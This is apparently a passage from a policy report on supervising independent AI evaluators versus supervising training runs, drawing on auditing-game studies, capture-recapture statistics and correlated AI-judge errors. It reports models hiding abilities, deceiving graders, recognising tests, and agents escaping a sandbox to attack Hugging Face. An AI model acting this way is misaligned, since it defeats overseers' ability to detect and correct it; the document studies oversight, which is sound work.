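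OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage. The possible reviewers or overseers it names are the company's own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

If developers had to send their safety cases to government, it could supervise a training run partly by reading documents, much as it would supervise an evaluator. That weakens Leicht's comparison. However, a supervisor could not tell from a safety case alone whether the developer had tested its graders. Evaluators inside the company could check such claims.

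### A reconstruction of the argument

The argument below for why evaluators might be easier to supervise is a reconstruction. It draws on some of Leicht's other points, but he does not make it.

1. A training run changes constantly, and an alarm may need an answer within minutes. An evaluator's finished report does not change, so a supervisor can study it weeks later.
2. A supervisor can check a sample of an evaluator's work, chosen in secret as in Gujarat. A sample of a training run may miss the one faulty environment that taught the model to cheat.
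3. A lawyer can discover that an evaluator has a financial tie to a developer without knowing how to train a model.
4. An evaluator knows only some of a developer's secrets, and inspecting its office does not interrupt the developer's work.
5. If a supervisor finds a bad evaluation late, it can order another one. If it finds a problem in a training run late, the model may already have escaped or attacked somebody.

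The two tasks compare as follows:

| | Supervising a training run | Supervising an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes for an alarm, days for a decision to resume | Days or weeks, unless the evaluator wants to stop a run |
| Volume of material | Data, environments, graders, checkpoints, transcripts and staff decisions | Reports, drafts, prompts and results, with samples of the underlying material |
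| Specialist staff | People who understand how the developer trains models | Lawyers and investigators for some checks, the same specialists for others |
| Secrecy | Potentially every important training secret | What the developer showed the evaluator |
| Intrusion | Officials regularly inside the developer | Mostly visits to the evaluator |
| Cost of a late finding | Harm may already have occurred | A repeat evaluation, or the same harm if the developer relied on the mistake |

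Checking an evaluator's report involves far less material than monitoring a developer's models. OpenAI's monitoring covers every token that the monitored models produce, and Help Net Security reported that it adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run them. Much of that work has to be automated. An official with the transcripts could probably check the hundred or so quotations in METR's private report on the Hugging Face attack in a few days, though this would not show what METR had overlooked.

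Supervising evaluators is also less intrusive than supervising training runs. Leicht compares putting officials inside AI companies to the Chinese Communist Party's practice across much of China's industry, and would rather keep a layer between government and the developer. Supervision becomes more intrusive if officials regularly ask the developer for models and transcripts to check the evaluator's work, but they would need to do this only for a sample of evaluations.

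The consequences of finding a mistake late support Leicht's case less strongly. Repeating an evaluation is cheap if the model has not been released. But if the developer has already released the model because of the mistaken evaluation, the harm may be as bad as if an official had missed the flaw during training.

Leicht's own proposal also contains a tension. He wants evaluators to watch how developers set up training runs and reinforcement learning environments, because government may need to act long before release. An evaluator who did this well would report mainly on the training run, and a supervisor would have to understand the run to judge the report.

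### Independence, method and conclusion

A supervisor needs to ask whether an evaluator is independent, whether it followed its method, and whether its conclusion was right. Suppose Larkfield, the invented evaluator, reports that none of the 40 checkpoints of Orrin's new model tried to deceive its graders.

Officials could check Larkfield's independence without access to Orrin's model. They would read Larkfield's contracts, trace its income, find out where its staff used to work and compare its drafts with the final report.

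The officials would check Larkfield's method by looking at whether it tested all 40 checkpoints with the prompts it listed and included every result. They could then rerun the tests on three checkpoints they picked. Orrin would have to provide those checkpoints, but the officials would not need to know how it had trained them.

Larkfield could pass both checks and still be wrong. The model might have recognised the tests, or it might have deceived its graders only during tasks that Larkfield never saw. Apollo's *we need 3rd party training run assessments* similarly argues that tests on checkpoints cannot establish whether a model deceives its graders during its actual training. To find out, officials would need Orrin's training environments, the model's attempts at the tasks, and somebody who could interpret them. They would then be examining the training run as well as supervising the evaluator.

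Checking Larkfield's conclusion could therefore take more work than checking the run alone, because the officials would also have to read Larkfield's report. But they would rarely need to do all that work. Larkfield might have narrowed thousands of transcripts to a few worrying ones, and the officials could start there. They would save less time if they suspected Larkfield had chosen the wrong transcripts.

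A supervisor would therefore need some way of finding out how often evaluators reach the right answer without repeating every investigation in full.

### Testing evaluators with planted flaws

One way to test evaluators is to give them a model with a deliberately trained flaw and see which of them find it. The supervisor knows the flaw in advance, which it rarely does with a real model.

In an early exercise of this kind, Marks and others trained a model to pursue high scores in unintended ways and to conceal this objective (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This result is encouraging but covers only one model.

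A harder exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), went much worse. It tested whether evaluators could recognise models that hide their abilities. Many of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. The other three did not, but two of them had odd habits intended to make them look suspicious.

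A second team, of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to investigate. It could question the models and study their internal activity, but could not train them. It classified one of the five correctly. It accused all three honest models of hiding their abilities, and the only model it was confident should be released was one of the two that were hiding theirs.

The investigators then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They caught the dishonest model they had recommended for release and cleared one of the honest models. But they lost confidence in their correct accusation against the other dishonest model, so they finished with two out of five models judged correctly. They did not have time to try training on every model and test, and the researchers think they would probably have done better if they had.

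Training access was the most useful kind in this exercise, which supports the view that judging a conclusion can require deep access to a model. The exercise also produced false accusations. A supervisor should include some honest models in its tests and penalise false alarms, because if it counted only missed flaws, an evaluator that accused every model would get full marks.

*AuditBench* is a more recent and much larger set of tests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit to it. One model praised the work of Anthropic's researchers but gave everyone else normal feedback. Another subtly favoured Russia's interests when it discussed policy.

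The investigator, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt counted as a success if any of its ten allowed guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with an ordinary chat interface and 58% with the best tool, which had another AI write a variety of text openings for the model to continue outside its usual chat format. Tools for examining the model's internal activity improved results on some models but worsened them on others, so deeper access wasn't enough unless the agent could use it well.

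Having the evidence also did not guarantee a correct conclusion. In one case, the agent had summaries showing that a model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but it mistook this for flattery. Someone checking the agent's records would have found both the relevant summaries and the mistaken conclusion.

These tests provide the best support for Leicht's claim. Sheshadri and colleagues used models that anyone can download, so a supervisor could test evaluators in the same way without entering a developer's premises or learning its secrets. The supervisor would need the developer's cooperation to plant a flaw in a real training run and see whether the developer noticed.

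Each test would need new models, because people cannot repeat an investigation once they know the answer. The supervisor should also set realistic deadlines and ask for evidence, so that lucky guesses earn little credit. It should still give little weight to small differences in scores. If an evaluator found eight out of ten planted flaws, its true success rate on similar models could plausibly be from 44% to 97% (the 95% confidence interval).

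### Why natural flaws may be different

An evaluator that scores well on planted flaws may still miss natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they planted each behaviour through short, narrow training, which may leave clearer traces inside the model. A natural flaw could develop gradually across hundreds of environments. Tests with planted flaws are also limited to flaws that people have already thought of.

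The difficulty also depends heavily on the method used to plant the flaw. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest, though the behaviours were the same. Nobody knows which kind future frontier models will resemble. A supervisor that used only the easiest kind could license evaluators that have little chance of finding flaws in practice.

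Natural flaws might instead be easier to find than the planted ones, unless the model detected the investigation and adapted. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to hide their abilities, so the models didn't need to reason about how to do it. A model that hid its abilities without such training might write down its plan, which an evaluator could read.

An evaluator also knows when it is in an exercise, so it may work harder than usual, as hospital accreditors may do in front of observers. It has reason to keep looking until it finds something, whereas in an ordinary assignment it may stop after a few days without results.

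Recordings of real incidents can help with some of these problems. OpenAI replayed the activity from the Hugging Face attack to its new monitoring system, and Business Today reported that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also recreated situations in which a model had misbehaved during internal use. Its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

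These were natural failures, but OpenAI had studied them before it tested the safeguards, and it graded its own results. An evaluator can also read about a famous incident in advance. A supervisor would do better to collect unpublished incidents from several developers and use each once, before the details become public. The supervisor would need a legal right to the recordings and would have to remove clues that identified the developer.

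### When supervising evaluators is easier

Leicht's claim holds when evaluators study saved versions of a model and the developer can wait for the results. The supervisor then has time to check the evaluators' independence and methods, repeat a few tests, and use planted flaws to estimate how reliable the evaluators are. The supervisor needs the right to see the evaluators' files and the models they tested, and a replacement ready for any evaluator it suspends. Developers have to rely on their own alarms for urgent problems, and somebody has to test those alarms.

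The claim that evaluators are easier to supervise than training runs is weaker when one developer works with many evaluators. Supervising all four of OpenAI's evaluators might take more work than examining one well-documented training run, particularly if the developer's safety case gathered the important evidence in one place.

The argument that evaluators are easier to supervise than training runs fails when the supervisor must decide quickly whether an evaluator is right. Leicht imagines evaluators who work inside a developer and can phone someone in government with the power to intervene. Suppose an evaluator at a developer called Orrin phones an official to report that the model in training has begun deceiving its graders, and asks for the run to stop. Orrin's engineers insist that one grader is faulty and that they can repair it by the evening. The official knows that the evaluator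 is independent and did well at finding flaws planted to test her, which is a reason to take her seriously.

The official could often sensibly order a short pause while others investigate. But before the run resumes, somebody has to look at the grader, the model's attempts and the engineers' proposed repair. If nobody in government can do that, the official must decide whether to believe the evaluator or the developer. A supervisor of evaluators still needs at least a few people who could supervise a training run, and a legal right to show them the evidence.

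## What evaluator and supervisor can both miss

Even a supervisor whose staff understand training runs may miss the same flaw as the evaluator, particularly if the two use similar tests. The flaws that both miss make up the residual blind spot. A simple formula gives its size, but nobody yet has reliable numbers to put into it for AI.

### How much remains after two checks

Suppose an evaluator misses a share *m* of a model's flaws. The supervisor re-inspects a share *s* of the evaluator's work and, within that part, finds a share *c* of the flaws the evaluator missed. The share of all flaws that nobody detects is:

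Undetected share = m(1 − sc)

In an example with invented numbers, the evaluator misses 20% of flaws (*m* = 0.20), and the supervisor re-inspects a quarter of the work (*s* = 0.25) and finds 60% of the missed flaws there (*c* = 0.60). Out of 100 flaws, the evaluator misses 20. If these are evenly spread, five are in the re-inspected quarter, and the supervisor finds three of them. Seventeen of the 100 flaws remain undetected, a share of 0.17.

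| Change | Undetected share |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.170 |
| Supervisor finds every missed flaw in the part it re-inspects (*c* = 1) | 0.150 |
| Supervisor re-inspects half the work (*s* = 0.50) | 0.140 |
| Evaluator misses half as many flaws (*m* = 0.10) | 0.085 |
| Supervisor re-inspects all the work (*s* = 1) | 0.080 |

Re-inspecting everything lowers the share most, but only slightly more than halving the evaluator's misses does, and it takes the supervisor four times as much work. A supervisor that re-inspects a quarter of the evaluator's work can remove at most a quarter of the misses, however skilled its staff are.

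Supervision can also lower *m*. In Gujarat, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the arrangement that included re-measurement. If *m* fell by the same proportion, from 0.20 to 0.04, the undetected share would be 0.034. But Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure smoke and mainly lacked a reason to report it honestly. The prospect of a second check will not help an AI evaluator that does not know how to find a flaw.

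The formula treats all flaws as equally serious. It also ignores the chance that finding a flaw in one report will help the supervisor find similar ones in others, so it may understate what a good supervisor achieves. But *c* is easy to overestimate, because a supervisor that finds 60% of ordinary flaws in an exercise will probably find a smaller share of those that a competent evaluator has missed.

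### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Biologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many errors remain in a document.

Suppose two teams search a model separately. One finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 12 on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 20 flaws, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws, its 15 flaws imply a total of 25:

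Estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25

Together the teams have found 23 different flaws (20 + 15 − 12), so the estimate leaves two unseen.

The calculation assumes that the model stays the same, that the searches are independent, and that a team is equally likely to find any flaw. Using a saved version of the model satisfies the first assumption, but the other two are doubtful. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several forms of the method on real inspections of software documents. The estimates tended to be too low. None of the forms was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and one evaluator and one supervisor would count as only two.

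Shared methods cause this kind of underestimate. Suppose a model has 40 flaws, 20 easy to find with the usual tests and 20 hard. Two teams use those tests, and each finds 16 easy flaws and two hard ones. Even if which ones each team finds is random, their lists will have about 13 flaws in common. The formula gives a total of 18 × 18 ÷ 13, or about 25. The teams have found about 23 between them, so the estimate is again that two flaws remain unseen, when the true number is about 17.

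People who count hard-to-reach groups have the same difficulty. In *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population*, a study of seven Cambodian cities, outreach workers helped carry out two counts. They were told to search beyond the places where they usually worked, but the researchers suspect that they still tended to search familiar places, and similar ones in both counts.

Neither list contains information about flaws that both teams had no chance of finding. If both teams tested a model only in English, their lists would be the same whether it had no flaws in other languages or a thousand. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that statistical models can fit the same lists equally well and produce arbitrarily different totals. Each total depends on an assumption about the unseen cases,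 and the data cannot be used to test that assumption. The paper advises against publishing any estimate if nobody can justify such an assumption.

A third search would help show whether the first two depended on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources for this reason, though it found only one study that used three.

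The estimate can also be much too high. If one team specialises in biology and the other in hacking, they might find 20 and 15 flaws with only one in common, and the formula would give a total of 300. The overlap would be small mostly because the teams were looking for different things. If two teams with similar tests find mostly different flaws, a supervisor can still infer that many more probably remain, but finding mostly the same flaws is only weak evidence that few remain.

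Asking evaluators to estimate how much they have found is cheaper. Briand and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the median error in inspectors' estimates of this kind was zero. AI evaluators might judge their own work similarly well, though they would have reason to sound confident if their licence depended on the answer.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) is about how likely the next use of an AI system is to produce a kind of failure that nobody saw in testing. The classic Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of trials. If five kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 1,000 trials, the chance that the next trial produces a new kind is about 0.5%.

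A developer that checks such an estimate after every trial might stop testing when the estimate happens to be low. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit that holds at a chosen confidence level however often the developer checks. On records of real coding agents, their limit was tighter than simpler ones based on Good–Turing.

The method requires tests that resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, and a reliable way to recognise failures. It measures how often new kinds of failure occur, not how much harm they do. Suppose a developer shows that the chance of a new kind of failure is below one in a million per session. If people used the model for 100 million sessions on its first day, up to about 100 sessions could still produce a new kind of failure, and one of those failures might be catastrophic.

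### Access and remit

The simplest reason an evaluator and a supervisor might miss the same flaw is that neither can see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance and consider the two highest not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. At the lower levels, they rely heavily on what the company tells them, so a supervisor that only reread their audit would depend on the same statements.

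The evaluator and the supervisor may also both have too little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. A supervisor that repeated the work by the same deadline would probably have to skip the same slow tests.

A second organisation can take part in an evaluation without having its own access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes, in which the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute designed tasks about fraud and phishing, and its staff co-authored the report, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya had run a model itself. The paper relied on published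 documents, which may leave out some of the work. Still, a supervisor that wrote questions for an evaluator to run would inherit any mistake in how the evaluator ran them.

Other flaws lie outside the remits of both the evaluator and the supervisor. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the developer never releases it. If the law confined evaluators and supervisors to released models, *s* would be zero for models used only inside the company, however skilled the supervisor was.

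*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) objects that current plans for evaluators concentrate on frontier models and catastrophes and neglect the products and workplaces in which people use those models after release. A company might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the second use may need an independent evaluation. Some of the co-authors belong to organisations that promote or provide AI evaluation, so they may benefit from a wider remit, but the gap is real. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly found that many red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, examine the model too narrowly and neglect the larger system around it.

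Kalkar and colleagues would require evaluators to state which version and uses each evaluation covered and what it left out. This would take little effort, and a supervisor could compare the exclusions across reports to find subjects that nobody was examining.

### Shared tests and shared AI tools

An evaluator and its supervisor can both have full access and still get the same wrong answer if they use the same software. *Agentic Security* (2026) reports that tools for testing AI systems often record an attempt they cannot score, perhaps because of a technical error, as one that found no problem. If 100 of 1,000 attempts reveal a flaw but such a tool cannot score 30 of those 100, it will report 70. A supervisor that reruns the test with the same tool will probably also get about 70, and may take the agreement as confirmation.

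Evaluators increasingly use AI models to grade answers and read transcripts, and these models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted ones. Their main group contained ten judges, made from five small models with two styles of instruction each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, where zero would mean no linear relationship and one would mean that they always erred together. The formula for the effective number of independent judges is:

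Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

The ten judges' votes contain about as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes, calculated as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21). This figure does not predict how often the majority will be right.

More capable judges were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers, were each right 91–93% of the time. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. METR analysed the Hugging Face attack mainly with a model that had taken part in it. Checking the results with another developer's leading model would have helped less than if the two models' errors were independent.

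Mixing strong and weak judges worked better. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority of this mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three leading models from different developers. A supervisor might still prefer the mixed group, because the supervisor is looking for errors that the evaluator's own tools would miss.

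Even a different type of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models built to make such decisions. One of the specialised models came with a warning that it might read some wording too literally. The language models had instructions to avoid this, but they repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors. The study covered only two specialised models and could not establish why the errors matched, though disagreement among the human graders may be one reason.

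### A small community and an unsettled science

People can share blind spots too. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Citing other researchers, they warn of a "monoculture" in which evaluators and developers have the same friends and similar ideas about which AI risks matter. A supervisor that hired from this pool would gain expertise but might also bring in the same assumptions.

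This concern is plausible, but Kalkar and colleagues do not measure how many flaws go unnoticed as a result. Close ties did not stop METR from contradicting OpenAI about the motive for the Hugging Face attack. The greater danger may be that a team leaves out important questions. Computer scientists, for example, might not think to ask how a tired nurse would use a model's advice. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that teams include people who know the setting where the system will be used.

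The science of evaluation is also immature. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She added that results have more sources of variation when evaluators test a larger system instead of a single model, and more again when they test several agents working together. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

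Ten honest teams may test a model on the same biology exam questions and get the same score without learning whether it can help someone in a laboratory. Kalkar and colleagues point to forensic science, where reviewers examine the evidence that a method works and the conditions in which it fails. They want similar studies for AI, and would require evaluators to say when no reliable method exists for a question. A supervisor should accept that answer, because insisting on a pass or a fail would lead to unsupported conclusions.

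### Which remedies fit which causes

| Remedy | Helps most with | Helps little with |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating evaluators | Familiarity with one developer | Tests and assumptions the whole field shares |
| Different methods | Shared tests and AI tools | Missing access |
| Rival evaluators | A firm that has stopped improving its tests | Subjects outside every evaluator's remit |
| Whistleblower channels | Missing access and narrow remits | Flaws that no employee has noticed |
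| Incident reports | Flaws of any kind that have had visible effects | Flaws that have not yet had any |
| Published results | Weak methods and unstated limits | Evidence that must stay secret |

A supervisor with a small budget should probably spend it first on methods that differ from the evaluator's, since it can change its own tests without a new law. If an evaluator has sent a model thousands of written questions, the supervisor could give experts a week to use the model on realistic tasks. The two sets of results would be harder to compare, but the supervisor would be more likely to find something new.

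Rotation is less useful against shared blind spots. A new evaluator may be less attached to the developer's staff, but if it has the same training and software as its predecessor, *c* will hardly improve. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work should review disputed findings. This would bring in fresh opinions without replacing the evaluator, but a panel that meets only over disputes will not examine flaws that everyone has missed.

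Kalkar and colleagues would hide test cases in evaluators' routine work where possible, to learn which evaluators are missing things without prompting them to make a special effort. This would be difficult inside a developer, whose staff would have to help prepare a convincing model and keep the secret.

Rivals find more if they come from outside the usual group of evaluators. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes an event at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where the organisers announced that the hackers would fail to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model. The hackers won $7,400 of the $10,000 prize money. The event shows that outsiders can be useful, but not that they found flaws a professional evaluator would have missed. The hackers could work freely because the model was open, whereas rivals need a developer's permission to examine its unreleased models.

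Whistleblower channels are the best way to uncover flaws outside the access or remit of both the evaluator and the supervisor, because employees know about internal uses and abandoned tests that never appear in a report. The supervisor should accept information about matters it has no power to inspect and pass it to a body that does. Otherwise an employee's warning could be missed for the same reason as the flaw.

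Kalkar and colleagues propose reporting results at several levels of detail. The developer and the supervisor would receive the full report, and the public would get a statement of the result and its limits. Researchers and standards bodies would see anonymized patterns from many evaluations, including recurring failures, so they would be well placed to notice if every evaluator relied on the same faulty tool. Publishing the full reports would let more people check them, but developers could train models to pass the published tests.

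Incident reports can reveal a flaw that neither the evaluator nor the supervisor could have found, but usually only after something has gone wrong. Brundage and colleagues want serious incidents and major changes to trigger new reviews, and want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. After an incident, the supervisor should also check other models that passed the same evaluation, because they may have the same flaw.

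### Why rare disasters teach so little

Evaluators of catastrophic risks rarely find out whether they were right, and even many quiet years tell them little.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year with careful evaluators and 3% with careless ones. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90% with careful evaluators and 74% with careless ones. After ten such years, someone who initially thought the evaluators were equally likely to be careful or careless should put the chance that they are careful at only 55%. These numbers are also invented, but the absence of any similarly rare disaster would be similarly weak evidence. American aviation's good record before the 737 MAX crashes was a poor guide to the quality of the FAA's supervision.

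Even a catastrophe would not settle whether the evaluators had been careless, because careful evaluators can also be unlucky. A catastrophe in the first year would raise the probability that they were careless from 50% to 75%. An investigation could reveal much more than the catastrophe itself, but only if the evaluators had kept their records.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Supervisors face the same dilemma when they choose which tests to require.

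Near misses, such as a blocked attempt to escape a sandbox or an alarm that staff wrongly dismissed, give more frequent feedback than disasters and do much less harm. But the number of reported near misses is a poor measure of safety, because it rises when people become more willing to report them. A supervisor that rewarded evaluators for reporting fewer near misses would encourage them to stop reporting.
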